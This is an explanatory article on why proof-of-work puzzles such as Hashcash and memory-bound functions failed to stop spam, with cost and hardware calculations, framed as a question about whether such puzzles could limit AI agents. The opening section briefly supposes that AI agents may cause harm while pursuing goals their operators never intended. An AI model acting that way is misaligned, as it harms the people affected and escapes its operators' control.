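# Why computational puzzles failed to stop spam, and whether they could limit AI agents

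## What is a computational puzzle, and how was it supposed to stop spam?

A proof-of-work puzzle is a calculation that a computer has to complete before another computer accepts its message or request. Solving the puzzle takes much more computation than checking the answer. Dwork and Naor, two computer scientists at IBM, first proposed the idea as a remedy for junk email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). They wanted to deter bulk mailing by requiring computation for each message, without charging anyone money. Engineers have since tried puzzles against attacks that flood a server with requests and against the crawlers that collect web pages for AI companies.

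AI agents could also be required to solve a puzzle before each action. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools (sending an email, opening an account, fetching a page), often without a person approving each one. Like a spammer's mailing program, it can act in large volume with little effort, since its operator can run a thousand copies almost as easily as one. Some agents do harm because their operators want them to, and others may do harm while pursuing goals that no operator intended. People first worked out in detail what a puzzle for each action can and cannot do for spam.

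### Why spam pays

Sending a message to one more address costs a bulk mailer almost nothing, so a mailing can make money even if nearly everyone deletes it. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, security researchers Laurie and Clayton (2004) collected the available figures. Newspaper reports on real campaigns gave response rates between 0.0023% and 0.0130%, and they tentatively settled on 0.003%, or one buyer for about every 33,000 messages. Spammers at the time charged advertisers around 0.005 cents a message, so reaching one buyer cost about $1.67, and any product that earned more than that per sale was worth advertising. One of their examples is a fake medicine that cost $2.50 to make and sold for $59.95, so the profit from a single sale would pay for more than a million messages.

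These numbers are rough, and the response rate comes from a handful of press reports. But even if the true rate were ten times lower, selling the fake medicine would still be profitable.

The same figures show why a small charge looked so promising. A message's margin is what it earns on average minus what it costs to send, and for the fake medicine this is about a sixth of a cent. A charge of one cent per message would make the spam unprofitable, while somebody who writes twenty emails a day would pay twenty cents a day.

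Dwork and Naor considered using laws or fees to limit junk mail. A law would have to define junk mail. A fee high enough to deter bulk mailers would make a note between friends cost about as much as a postage stamp, and they feared that people would then use email too little. They wanted to "restrain, but not prohibit", so they proposed that senders use computing time, which most computers have to spare, instead of money.

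### Dwork and Naor's pricing function

In Dwork and Naor's scheme, the sender's computer must evaluate what they call a pricing function before the mail goes out. The function takes moderate effort to compute, but the recipient can check the answer easily. They give the example of 10 seconds of processor time for the sender and a hundredth of a second for the recipient. Computing the function for a thousand messages must also take about a thousand times as much computation as for one. They warn against one candidate function because a bulk mailer, with some preparation and a moderate amount of storage, could solve many instances of it with far less computation per message than a person sending a single letter.

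Their simplest pricing function uses square roots, calculated with remainders. For example, 5 times 5 is 25, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by the prime number 23, so 5 is a square root of 2 "modulo 23". Checking this takes one multiplication. Finding the 5 from the 2 takes longer, and for a prime of 1,024 binary digits the best known methods need about a thousand multiplications. The gap grows with the size of the prime.

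To send an email, the sender's computer condenses the text, the time and the recipient's address into one short number, computes the pricing function of that number and attaches the answer. The recipient's mail program checks the answer and discards the email if the answer is wrong or the time is too far from the current time. Because the address is part of the calculation, sending the same email to a second person requires a second calculation.

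This would also hinder mailings that people want, such as a conference's call for papers. Dwork and Naor therefore preferred pricing functions with a shortcut, a secret number that lets its holder compute the function easily. A pricing authority would choose the function, set the fees and give the shortcut to trusted agents. A legitimate bulk mailer would pay an agent, who would produce all the answers with little computation. Each user could also keep a list of frequent correspondents who could send mail without computing an answer.

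The central authority is the weak part of the plan because everybody has to accept it. When network operators discussed the 1992 proposal on a mailing list decades later, Petach (2025), in *anti-spam WKBIs, Worsening google service reputation and abuse*, called the authority a "non-starter". Another engineer then pointed out that a version without one already existed.

### One Hashcash stamp, step by step

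That version is Hashcash, which Adam Back, then at the University of Exeter, released as a working program in March 1997 with the announcement *[ANNOUNCE] hash cash postage implementation* (1997). Back writes in *Hashcash* (2002) that he did not know of Dwork and Naor's work at the time. After reading it, he wrote in *hashcash / Dwork-Naor paper* (1998) that the two approaches were very similar, except that Dwork and Naor's functions took more computation to check and came with a shortcut. He agreed that the shortcut added flexibility but was less sure about the mailings it was meant for, because he was himself getting "no end of spam conference calls".

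Hashcash replaces the square roots with a hash function, a procedure that turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. It is quick and always gives the same output for the same text, but nobody can predict the output without running it. Hashcash uses SHA-1, which produces 160 bits, each a zero or a one. Changing a single letter of the text changes about half of the bits, in no discernible pattern. So anyone who wants a text whose hash begins with, say, twenty zeros has no better method than to try one text after another.

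A Hashcash stamp is a short line of text that travels in the header of an email. The manual page of Debian's *hashcash*, which Back wrote, has this example:

`1:24:040806:foo::511801694b4cd6b0:1e7297a`

| Field | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | Identifies the format |
| Bits | 24 | Number of leading zeros the sender promises |
| Date | 040806 | 6 August 2004 |
| Recipient | foo | Normally an email address |
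| Extension | (empty) | Leaves room for later additions |
| Random value | 511801694b4cd6b0 | Keeps the stamps of different senders from coinciding |
| Counter | 1e7297a | The part that changes during the search |

The sender's computer writes down everything up to the random value, adds a counter and hashes the whole line. If the hash begins with enough zeros, the stamp is finished. Otherwise the computer changes the counter and hashes again.

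The recipient's program has much less work to do. It checks that the address is the recipient's, that the date is neither in the future nor more than 28 days old (allowing two days for inaccurate clocks), and that the hash of the line begins with the required zeros. It then checks the stamp against a file of those it has already accepted. No step involves a secret or a third party, so any recipient can start asking for stamps without permission.

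In the 1997 program, the opening bits of the sender's hash had to match those of a second hash, computed from the date and the recipient's name. Two other programmers, Hal Finney and Thomas Boschloo, independently suggested requiring a row of zeros instead, which is just as fair and halves the work of checking.

### Why k zeros take about 2^k attempts

Each bit of a hash is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the chance that the first bit is 0 is 1/2, that the first two are both 0 is 1/4, and that the first k are all 0 is p = 1/2^k. Let E be the average number of attempts until one succeeds. The sender always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and has to start again. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p = 2^k.

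For k = 20, the default in Hashcash, that is 1,048,576 attempts. Each further zero doubles the sender's work, but the recipient still computes only one hash, so whoever demands the stamp can set the difficulty (the expected amount of calculation) as high as they like.

The number of attempts varies widely around the average. About half of all searches for a 20-bit stamp end within 727,000 attempts, but one in twenty takes more than three million. Back's 1997 demonstration searched for a 17-bit stamp, which takes 131,072 attempts on average, and finished after 57,450. This variation can mean an annoying wait for someone sending a single email, but it evens out for a spammer who needs a million stamps.

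*Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols* (Jakobsson and Juels, 1999) gave the first formal definition of a proof of work. A prover shows a verifier that she has performed a certain amount of computation within a specified time. The puzzle has a workload of w steps at probability p if nobody who performs fewer than w steps can pass with a chance noticeably greater than p. For instance, someone who stops after 100,000 hashes has about a 9% chance of holding a valid 20-bit stamp. Jakobsson and Juels also ask for independence, so that work on one puzzle does not make the next one easier. This is another form of Dwork and Naor's requirement that solving many puzzles together should not reduce the work per puzzle.

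### Why a spammer cannot use a stamp twice

The stamp contains the recipient's address so that a spammer cannot make one stamp and attach it to every message. A stamp for one person fails the check at everyone else's mailbox, so a million recipients require a million searches. The file of used stamps stops the spammer from sending the same person a hundred messages with one stamp. The date keeps this file small, since the program can delete any stamp old enough to fail the date check. Without the random value, two honest people who write to the same address on the same day might produce identical stamps, and the program would reject the later one.

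The sender chooses the date on a Hashcash stamp and can make stamps in advance, so Hashcash falls short of Jakobsson and Juels's definition because it shows that somebody did the work but not exactly when. Back describes an attacker who spends a year computing stamps that all become valid on one day and then overwhelms a server with them. To prevent this, he suggests including in each stamp a public number that nobody can know beforehand, such as the week's winning lottery numbers. Making stamps in advance matters little for spam, though, because a spammer must still compute every stamp, and the scheme depends on the work required per message.

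### From seconds to messages a day

A day has 86,400 seconds, so if the puzzle for each message takes C seconds on average, one processor running all day can send 86,400/C messages. At Dwork and Naor's figure of 10 seconds, that is 8,640 messages.

C depends on the machine. Back tested the first version on a computer that managed 7,218 hashes a second, so a 20-bit stamp would have taken it about 145 seconds and limited it to about 600 messages a day. A few years later, according to the Debian manual, a 3 GHz Pentium 4 needed 25 seconds for a 24-bit stamp, which implies roughly 1.6 seconds for 20 bits, or 55,000 messages a day. Part of the difference is because Back had not yet optimised his first program, but a fixed number of zeros still gives less protection every year as computers get faster.

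In 1997, Back thought that a filter requiring 20-bit stamps "would put spammers out of business overnight", because a million stamps would take more computing than spammers had. A million stamps would have taken more than four and a half years on his test machine, but 18 days on the Pentium 4. The security company Kaspersky (2026) reports that spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025. That figure alone is weak evidence about how well stamps work, because mail systems never required them and at most gave stamped mail some credit in their spam filters.

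The more serious doubt is whether any value of C would make spamming unprofitable while sparing practically everyone else, as both Dwork and Naor's scheme and Back's assume. A puzzle takes the same computing time whether the message is legitimate or spam, so only volume separates an honest sender from a spammer. If C is 10 seconds, someone who sends 50 messages a day uses a little over eight minutes of computing, mostly in the background, and hardly notices. A spammer who wants to send a million a day needs 116 machines running day and night. The same C would also have to spare a small shop that confirms a few thousand orders a day.

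The puzzle must deter spammers without blocking legitimate senders, even though some people own much faster machines than others. Later designers tried to reduce this problem with puzzles that depend on memory instead of the processor. Laurie and Clayton used real figures to compare how much mail spammers and legitimate senders send, and concluded that no single level of difficulty would work. They added that the same kind of analysis is relevant wherever people use proof of work to limit attackers.

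## How hard would the puzzle have had to be?

Laurie and Clayton looked for a value of C, the seconds of computing per message, that would stop spammers but still let honest people send enough mail. They calculated it once for a spammer who buys computers and once for spammers who break into other people's. Then they compared the results with the amount of mail that customers of an internet provider had sent.

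Laurie and Clayton corrected their paper in September 2004, after Ted Wobber, a co-designer of the memory-based puzzles, pointed out an arithmetic error in the May version. They do not say which number was wrong, but it was probably the profit an advertiser would need per sale. The May version put this at $4.35 or more for an advertiser who paid 0.1 cents a message and made a sale on 0.0023% of messages. One sale would take 43,478 messages, which would cost $43.48 at that price.

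### What an honest machine sends

Any limit on spammers also limits everyone else, so the calculation starts with ordinary mail. In June 2004 the market research firm Radicati estimated that the world sent 72.4 billion emails a day, and the filtering company Brightmail estimated that 65% of email was spam. That makes about 47 billion spam messages and 25 billion legitimate ones. A survey of internet addresses suggested that there were 260 million computers, so each sent an average of about 96 legitimate messages a day, or roughly 100.

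Laurie and Clayton then subtracted 40% for mailing lists. A server that forwards one message to 5,000 subscribers can hardly solve 5,000 puzzles, so they assumed that the message's author would solve one and the subscribers would accept their copies without checking. They based the 40% on the incoming mail of a British internet provider with 200,000 customers, counting any sender who had written to more than ten customers as a list. This leaves 60 messages a day for the average machine.

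### A spammer who buys computers

Buying, powering and connecting an ordinary PC cost about $1 a day. Without a monitor, the PC cost about $500 and lasted about 1,000 days, which works out to 50 cents a day. Running at 120 watts, it used 2.88 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost 24.5 cents at 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ten machines could share an internet connection for less than 25 cents a day each.

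The spammer also wants a wage. Laurie and Clayton assume $100 a day from 100 machines, or $1 per machine. With running costs of another $1, each machine must earn 200 cents a day. At the 2004 price of 0.005 cents a message, that takes 200/0.005 = 40,000 messages. To keep a machine below that number, a puzzle must take at least 86,400/40,000 = 2.2 seconds, which nobody would mind. If the spammer only wants to cover the running costs, 20,000 messages are enough, and the puzzle must take at least 4.3 seconds.

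But if sending became more expensive, the price spammers charge would rise above 0.005 cents a message, because the advertisers with the least to gain would drop out and the others would pay more. The prices here come from *Stopping Outgoing Spam* (Goodman and Rounthwaite, 2004), which collected what spammers had told newspapers. One spammer, Richard Colbert, used to charge $900 for a million messages, or about 0.1 cents each, before competition pushed prices as low as $25 a million. If the price went back to 0.1 cents, a machine would cover its cost of 200 cents a day with 200/0.1 = 2,000 messages. Since a day has 86,400 seconds, the puzzle would then have to take 86,400/2,000 = 43.2 seconds.

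Advertisers could afford the higher price. With one buyer for every 33,333 messages, a sale would cost them $33.33, while a mortgage lead was worth $50, a mobile phone sale about $85 and a sale of the fake medicine $57.45. This response rate of 0.003% is partly inferred from a news story about playing cards picturing wanted Iraqi officials, a fad of 2003. The cards sold to 0.0127% of recipients, reportedly four times the rate for products such as printer ink.

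Some spammers were already earning more than 0.1 cents. In slides for a talk in July 2004, Laurie and Clayton cite commissions of $500 to $1,200 per million messages for printer ink, or 0.05 to 0.12 cents a message, and $5,000 per million for the cards on the best days. The same division gives the puzzle that each kind of spam would have required:

| A message earns | Example | Break-even messages per machine per day | Seconds per message |
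|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 cents | Usual price in 2004 | 40,000 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 cents | Colbert's old price | 2,000 | 43 |
| 0.172 cents | Fake medicine, sold by the spammer | 1,160 | 74 |
| 0.255 cents | Mobile phones, sold by the spammer | 784 | 110 |
| 0.5 cents | Playing cards on the best days | 400 | 216 |

So a limit of 2,000 messages a day would still leave the most profitable spam worth sending, as Laurie and Clayton concede. The table also shows how cheap computing is. If a machine has to bring in 200 cents a day, a charge of one cent per message is equivalent to 432 seconds of its work, so sending twenty emails would keep it busy for 2.4 hours.

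### Spammers who use other people's computers

Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic to assume that spammers would not buy computers. Many mail systems already blocked mail from spammers' own machines, so spammers sent it through computers they had broken into. One security company estimated that the MyDoom virus infected a million machines in January 2004, and another estimated half that. The virus infected one in 85 of the British provider's customers, a rate that would mean three million infected machines worldwide. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled one million machines.

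A spammer pays next to nothing for a compromised machine, so there is no break-even point to calculate. "Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work instead starts from how much spam people would tolerate, and sets the target at 1% of legitimate mail volume. With 25 billion legitimate messages a day, that allows 250 million spam messages, or 250 for each of the million compromised machines. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle must take 86,400/250, or about 346 seconds, which is nearly six minutes.

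Without a puzzle, the same million machines would each have to send 47,000 messages a day to produce all the world's spam. This is plausible, because the exploited machines at the British provider sent an average of 21,000 a day.

They would have liked a target of 0.1%, but a machine could then send only 25 messages a day, spending almost an hour on each, and the average legitimate sender's machine sends 60. Goodman and Rounthwaite also worried about stolen computing time, and suggested lengthening the puzzle to five or even thirty minutes per message for the first messages from a new account. After that, the sender would have no more puzzles to solve. If every message took thirty minutes, a machine could send 48 a day.

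### Headroom

Headroom is the number of messages a day that the puzzle still permits one machine, divided by the number an average honest user needs. A spammer who buys computers will choose fast ones, while other people use what they have, and even the best memory-based puzzles took four times as long on slow machines as on fast ones. A puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds on the spammer's computer, limiting it to 2,000 messages a day, can take 173 seconds on an honest user's, limiting it to 500. If the average honest user sends 60 messages a day, the headroom is 500/60, or about 8, rather than the 33 calculated from the spammer's limit.

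The headroom for compromised machines is 250/60, or about 4. Laurie and Clayton do not divide by four again to allow for differences in machine speed, because spammers would break into fast and slow machines alike. Someone whose machine is slower than most still has less headroom than 4.

They had hoped for a factor of many thousands. The formula for compromised machines shows how far away that was. Let E be the number of legitimate messages a day, M the number of machines on the internet, N the number of compromised ones and S the tolerated spam as a fraction of legitimate mail. The limit per machine is S × E/N. The average honest machine sends 0.6 × E/M, since lists account for the other 40%. Dividing one by the other gives

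headroom = (S × M) / (0.6 × N)

E has dropped out of the formula, so the result does not depend on Radicati's estimate of the world's email. With S = 0.01 and 260 machines for every compromised one, the formula gives a headroom of 4.3. A headroom of 1,000 would require 60,000 machines for every compromised one, or about 4,300 compromised machines worldwide, but MyDoom alone infected at least half a million.

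### The mail of 50,000 customers

Because an average doesn't show how much the heaviest senders send, Laurie and Clayton counted the messages that each of about 50,000 customers sent through the British provider's mail server on one weekday. They excluded one customer whose machine a spammer was using, four with a virus, and 145 whose faulty settings kept sending the same mail in a loop.

Of the rest, 93.5% sent fewer than 60 messages. A small minority sent far more:

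| Puzzle set against | Daily limit tested | Customers over it | Hourly limit | Users over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought machines | 480 (8 × 60) | 0.62% | about 21 | 5% |
| Compromised machines | 240 (4 × 60) | 1.56% | 11 | 13% |

The daily limits would stop about 310 or 780 customers in a sample of 50,000, depending on the limit. Each of these customers sends several times the average amount of mail, so together they account for a disproportionate share of it. Some run mailing lists and might be exempt, but others are online businesses.

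The hourly limits matter because a spammer's machine runs day and night, while many people switch theirs on just long enough to write their mail. A limit of 250 messages a day is about 11 an hour. The September paper gives the other limit as 83 an hour, which is 2,000 divided by 24, but the 5% figure cannot belong to that limit. In the July slides, Laurie and Clayton report that only 1% of users sent more than 73 messages in an hour, so no more than 1% can have sent over 83. If the limit also takes slow machines into account, it is 2,000 divided by 4 and then by 24, or about 21 an hour, and 5% is then plausible.

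The 13% who went over the hourly limit would face an annoyance, because their mail would be late but would still go out. If each stamp takes 346 seconds, someone who writes twenty messages in an hour has to leave the computer on for nearly two hours to send them all. A mail program could shorten the wait by preparing stamps for regular correspondents in advance. The 1.56% who went over the daily limit would have a more serious problem, because they could not send all their mail however long they left the machine running.

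The calculation ignores that businesses could also buy more computers to solve the puzzles. If a spammer can buy a computer that sends 2,000 messages a day and costs $1 a day to run, so can a shop. A shop that confirms 5,000 orders a day would need three such machines, or twenty under the stricter limit of 250 messages a day per machine, and most shops with that many orders could pay $20 a day. A charity with a large membership, or anyone who sends a lot of mail without earning anything from it, would find the cost harder to meet.

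### How wrong could the inputs be?

The spam prices are the least reliable of the numbers. Goodman and Rounthwaite took them from interviews with spammers, "who are not known for their honesty", and found no clear standard price. Their examples range from 0.00125 cents to about 0.1 cents a message. The top figure is what one man remembered charging, although the commissions for printer ink support it.

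The response rate that Laurie and Clayton assumed may be too high. ClickZ's *Spam Economics* reports that Howard Carmack, known as the Buffalo Spammer, made 36 sales of a herbal stimulant from ten million emails. That is a rate of 0.00036%, about an eighth of the one they assumed. If the fake medicine sold equally badly, each message would earn 0.02 cents. A nine-second puzzle would then be enough to make it unprofitable, and the headroom would be about 40.

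Later revenue figures also suggest that the average spam message earned very little. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertise took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Divided among 47 billion messages a day, the volume of June 2004, this is roughly 0.001 cents per message, and a half-second puzzle would have cost spammers at least that much. But most of those messages were competing with one another or ending up in filters, and Goodman and Rounthwaite expected that if very little spam got through, whatever did would be worth more. The necessary difficulty therefore depended on what a message would earn after puzzles were introduced, which nobody could observe.

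The cost of a machine is also uncertain, though less so. Goodman and Rounthwaite put it at $1,000 a year including maintenance, or $2.74 a day, compared with Laurie and Clayton's $1. With the same wage added, the higher figure raises the limit at 0.1 cents a message to 3,740 messages a day and the headroom to about 16. Special-purpose hardware would reduce the headroom.

The count of computers is probably too low, because it misses machines with no direct connection to the internet. With more computers, each sends less mail on average and the headroom grows. The true number could not be ten times higher, since that would be 2.6 billion computers and Radicati counted only 578 million email users. The count affects only the headroom, not the limits of 2,000 and 250, so the same customers would exceed those limits whatever the count.

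The exemption for mailing lists makes puzzles look better than they are. It removes 10 billion messages a day from the calculation, but a project at Berkeley had estimated all mailing-list mail at 100 million. Laurie and Clayton had reason to think the Berkeley estimate too low, because it covered only one large host of lists. If it were right, the average honest machine would send about 96 messages that need a puzzle, and the headroom would fall from 8 and 4 to about 5 and 2.6. Their rule of ten recipients also counts a shop's newsletter as a list, so the shop's customers would have to tell their mail programs to let it through.

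Changing the two most important inputs by a factor of ten in each direction gives:

| Assumption | Messages a day for an honest machine | Headroom | Customers who send more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam earns 0.01 cents a message | 5,000 | 83 | under 0.13% |
| **Spam earns 0.1 cents (as published)** | 500 | 8 | about 0.62% |
| Spam earns 1 cent | 50 | 0.8 | at least 6.5% |
| 100,000 compromised machines | 2,500 | 42 | under 0.13% |
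| **1 million compromised machines (as published)** | 250 | 4 | about 1.56% |
| 10 million compromised machines | 25 | 0.4 | at least 6.5% |

The 0.13% bound comes from the May version, in which Laurie and Clayton report that this share of customers sent more than 1,750 messages a day. The headroom in every row falls far short of the thousands they wanted. But in the two favourable rows, the daily limit would affect fewer than one customer in 750, and their verdict that the system was "completely infeasible" would be hard to defend. Both favourable assumptions would have to hold at once, because a spammer who cannot make money with bought computers can use stolen ones. The infections at the British provider suggest that the figure of a million compromised machines was, if anything, too low.

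Their verdict also depends on their target, which they call arbitrary. They wanted the puzzle alone to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate mail, although the best commercial filters of the time only managed 6%. If everyone had adopted the 43.2-second puzzle, a million compromised machines would each have sent 2,000 spam messages a day. The total of 2 billion a day would have been about 8% of legitimate mail, and 96% less spam than before. The filters were catching about 97% of spam. If they had caught the same share of what remained, the spam getting through would have fallen to about 0.25% of legitimate mail.

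In *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, Clayton (2018) put the conclusion more strongly, writing that if honest people can manage the work, it is too little to reduce spammers' ability to send by much, and it drives out only the spam with low profit margins. By the paper's own figures that goes too far, since a 96% cut is large. But the cut depends on spammers having no more than a million machines of ordinary speed. To get back to 47 billion messages a day, they would have needed 23.5 million, or one in eleven of all the computers in the survey.

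## Why does an attacker pay less than an honest user?

Someone who needs a million stamps a day can buy hardware that computes them far faster than a laptop, or can use other people's computers. Clayton explained in 2018 that puzzles fail because spammers have more computers than honest people, have stolen some of them, and can afford to buy more. Designers found puzzles that narrow the gap between fast and slow machines, but these puzzles also make an ordinary stolen computer more useful to the thief.

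### Why hashing suits special hardware

A hash function puts its input through a fixed series of simple operations. SHA-256, the newer relative of SHA-1 that Bitcoin uses, has 64 rounds of additions, rotations and similar steps. Each round uses the result of the one before, so extra processors do little to speed up a single hash. But a search for a 20-bit stamp takes about a million independent attempts, so a thousand processors can try a thousand counters at once.

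Taylor (2017) describes the hardware Bitcoin miners used to compute hashes faster. The miners earn new coins by being the first to find an input whose hash falls below a set value, which in effect means a hash with enough leading zeros. A fast six-core processor made 33 million attempts a second, but much of its circuitry is for handling irregular programs and is wasted on hashing. A $450 graphics card made 675 million attempts a second because it has many simple arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different data.

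Miners then turned to FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can rearrange. They laid out the 64 rounds one after another like an assembly line, so the chip worked on 64 attempts at once and finished one every clock cycle. A board with four such chips was only a little faster than the graphics card, but it drew 39 watts instead of 200. Purpose-built chips (ASICs) have the same assembly line in permanent circuits. A 2017 Bitcoin machine made 13.5 trillion attempts a second and used about 460 times less energy per attempt than the FPGA board.

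Bitcoin's chips cannot make Hashcash stamps, because they can only compute SHA-256 twice in a row and Hashcash uses SHA-1. Stamps would have needed their own chip, and the first copy of a new chip is expensive. Butterfly Labs, one of the earliest makers of Bitcoin chips, spent about $500,000 on the templates for printing the circuits. But if spam brings in $200 million a year, as Rao and Reiley estimated, a business that sold stamps to spammers could have earned that back.

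### What a stamp costs now

A phone with a Snapdragon 865 chip computed 33 million SHA-1 hashes a second in *Snapdragon 865 Benchmark* (begemot, 2023). Apple's M4 laptop chip computes 2.4 billion and Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card 70 billion. A Bitcoin mining machine released in January 2026 computes 318 trillion hashes a second at 3,498 watts, according to ASIC Miner Value's *Antminer S23 (318Th/s)*. The table shows what a 20-bit stamp costs on each device. The figure for the Bitcoin machine is for a similar puzzle that uses Bitcoin's hash function.

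| Machine | Hashes per second | Energy per hash (billionths of a joule) | Time per stamp | Electricity for a million stamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 33 million | 150 | 32 milliseconds | 0.4 cents |
| Laptop | 2.4 billion | 8 | 0.43 milliseconds | 0.02 cents |
| Graphics card | 70 billion | 8 | 15 microseconds | 0.02 cents |
| Bitcoin machine | 318 trillion | 0.011 | 3.3 nanoseconds | 0.00003 cents |

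The energy figures assume that the phone draws 5 watts, the laptop 20 and the graphics card its rated 575, and that electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The phone's speed is an underestimate, because the test used only its main processor and ran in a virtual machine. But all the speeds are for native programs, and code in a web browser is slower.

Back's 1997 test machine would have needed more than four and a half years to compute a million stamps, and the graphics card needs 15 seconds. Requiring more zeros makes stamps slow to compute again, but it doesn't change the ratio between machines' speeds. The card is still 29 times as fast as the laptop and about 2,100 times as fast as the phone.

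The differences in electricity use are smaller. The card and the laptop use about the same energy per hash, because the laptop's test ran on its built-in graphics processor. The difference in speed matters more because an honest sender has one or two devices and won't wait long, while a spammer can keep buying cards as long as each one pays for itself.

Laurie and Clayton's calculation comes out much worse with this hardware. A $2,000 card that lasts 1,000 days costs $2 a day, plus $1.38 for electricity. At 0.1 cents a message, a spammer breaks even at about 3,400 messages a day, so the puzzle has to take at least 25 seconds on the card to make spam unprofitable. The same puzzle takes 12 minutes on the laptop, which could then send 119 messages a day, twice as many as Laurie and Clayton's average honest machine sent. On the phone it takes 15 hours. Shostack + Friends' *Will Proof-of-Work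 Die a Green Death?*, written when programmers were just starting to use graphics cards for general computing, also objected that honest senders were moving to smartphones while spammers had compromised servers.

The chips in AI data centres do not widen the gap further. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that the RTX 5090, a gaming card, beat far more expensive AI chips from Nvidia and AMD at hashing.

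### Puzzles that wait for memory

Mike Burrows, a computer scientist at Microsoft, suggested a puzzle that depends on memory speed. A processor has to wait for a number from main memory, and the wait varies much less between machines than processor speed does. In *Moderately Hard, Memory-bound Functions*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (2003) measured the wait on five machines that people used for email, from a $3,000 server to a pocket organiser. The machines' clock speeds differed by a factor of 12 and their memory read times by a factor of 4.2.

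Every processor also has a cache, a small store of fast memory for recently used data. A memory-bound puzzle therefore has to use more data than the cache can hold and access that data in an unpredictable order.

Abadi and colleagues start from a function F that turns any number below 2^22 (about four million) into another number in the same range, with no discernible pattern. Computing F is quick. Working out which inputs lead to a given output is slow, unless one has a table that lists them. The recipient picks a secret number x₀ and computes

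x₁ = F(x₀) xor 0, x₂ = F(x₁) xor 1, x₃ = F(x₂) xor 2

and so on for k steps. The operation "xor" mixes in the number of the step, which removes a shortcut through repeating cycles. The recipient then gives the sender the last number and a short checksum of the whole path, and the sender has to find x₀.

The sender's computer first builds the table for F. This takes one to six seconds, and the same table can be used for a whole batch of puzzles. The table was 16 to 24 megabytes, too large for the caches of the time. The computer then works backwards from the last number, looking up at each step which numbers could have come before.

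The sender has to search many false trails. In a random function, each number has one predecessor on average. A number on the true path has its predecessor on that path and, on average, one more by coincidence. Each coincidental predecessor also has one predecessor on average, so the expected number of candidates on a false trail stays the same at each step. After d steps back there are about d + 1 candidates, and the total over k steps is (k + 1)(k + 2)/2, or roughly k²/2. The sender finds the right one about halfway through, after k²/4 lookups, while the recipient computed F only k times. With k = 8,192, the sender needs 16.8 million lookups, which take about two seconds, and the recipient needs about a millisecond to set the puzzle.

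Computing 100 Hashcash stamps took between 110 and 1,920 seconds on the five machines, a 17.5-fold difference. A batch of 128 memory-bound puzzles took between 22 and 100 seconds, a 4.5-fold difference. A $600 desktop was slightly faster than the $3,000 server, so a spammer would have gained nothing by buying the server.

### Where the factor of four comes from

*On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) analyses a weakness in this design. An attacker can use a table half the size, small enough for a large cache, by computing F about four times for every lookup. Once processors can do that in less time than one memory read, the time needed to solve the puzzle depends on processor speed again. Whoever sets the puzzle can choose a slower F, but then checking takes longer too.

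Dwork and colleagues replaced F with a fixed table of about four million truly random numbers, which nobody can compress or recompute. The sender's computer combines the message, the addresses, the date and a trial number into a starting state. It then takes a walk of 2,048 steps through the table, and what it reads at each step helps determine where it reads next. If a hash of the final state ends in enough zeros, the puzzle is solved. If not, the computer raises the trial number and starts another walk. At 0.2 microseconds per read, ten seconds allows about 24,400 walks. To check the solution, the recipient repeats only the successful one.

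They timed it on ten machines. A set-top box with a 233 MHz processor took 43 times as long as the fastest workstation to solve a Hashcash puzzle, but only 4.6 times as long as the fastest machine to solve their own puzzle. Laurie and Clayton's factor of four comes from that second ratio. The slowest ordinary computer, an old laptop, took 2.7 times as long as the fastest machine. With that ratio, the headroom against a spammer who buys computers would have been about 12 instead of 8.

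The result depends on the attacker using an ordinary computer. Dwork and colleagues mention that a special processor with a very large, fast cache might defeat the puzzle, but they don't consider the cost of building one. In *Microsoft publicly announces Penny Black PoW postage project*, Back (2003) repeated an argument that memory-bound puzzles could be easier to attack with custom hardware than Hashcash is, because an attacker could attach fast memory to a slow, very cheap processor and save most of the price of a computer. Back was not sure that this was right.

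The timings also involve one walk at a time. A cheating sender can follow many walks at once, so that the processor works on one while it waits for another's data. Dwork and colleagues made the state of each walk large to limit the benefit, but a machine that can keep many memory requests in progress, such as a graphics card, still has an advantage.

They also question whether the puzzle should take the same time on every machine. If a very cheap processor solves it as quickly as an expensive one, a spammer will buy cheap processors. They suggest it might be better to let slow machines take longer, and have their owners pay a service to compute the answers. Abadi and colleagues had already considered such services and distrusted them, because two large email providers could agree to accept each other's mail and skip the computation.

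### Equihash, Argon2 and RandomX

Cryptocurrencies later gave people a strong reason to attack memory-dependent puzzles, since a chip that solved them cheaply would earn money every day. Equihash, which Biryukov and Khovratovich published in 2016, requires the solver to find matching values in a large list. The developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash adopted it, hoping to keep mining on ordinary computers. In 2018 the Chinese manufacturer Bitmain began selling a purpose-built Equihash machine that did the work of more than a dozen good graphics cards while using about as much power as one.

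Argon2 won a public competition for password-hashing functions in 2015. It fills a block of memory of adjustable size and repeatedly reads from it, so an attacker who wants to test many passwords in parallel needs a separate block of memory for each. No major cryptocurrency depends on Argon2 alone, so nobody has had the same incentive to build a chip for it.

RandomX, which the cryptocurrency Monero introduced in 2019, includes Argon2. It makes the solver run randomly generated programs that use a large amount of memory and most of what an ordinary processor can do, so a chip that is good at RandomX has to resemble an ordinary processor. Bitmain still built a machine for it, which computes about 212,000 RandomX hashes a second at 1,350 watts. Kryptex's *Mining on Phones and Android* lists 5,000 to 6,000 hashes a second for a mid-range desktop processor, AMD's Ryzen 5 5600. About 39 of these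 processors would match Bitmain's machine, and at their rated 65 watts each they would draw less than twice as much power.

So a determined manufacturer improved energy efficiency about twofold for RandomX, compared with thousands of times for plain hashing. RandomX also narrows the speed gap between ordinary machines. According to Kryptex, a phone peaks at 400 to 650 hashes a second, about a tenth of the desktop's speed.

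### Puzzles that nobody can divide up

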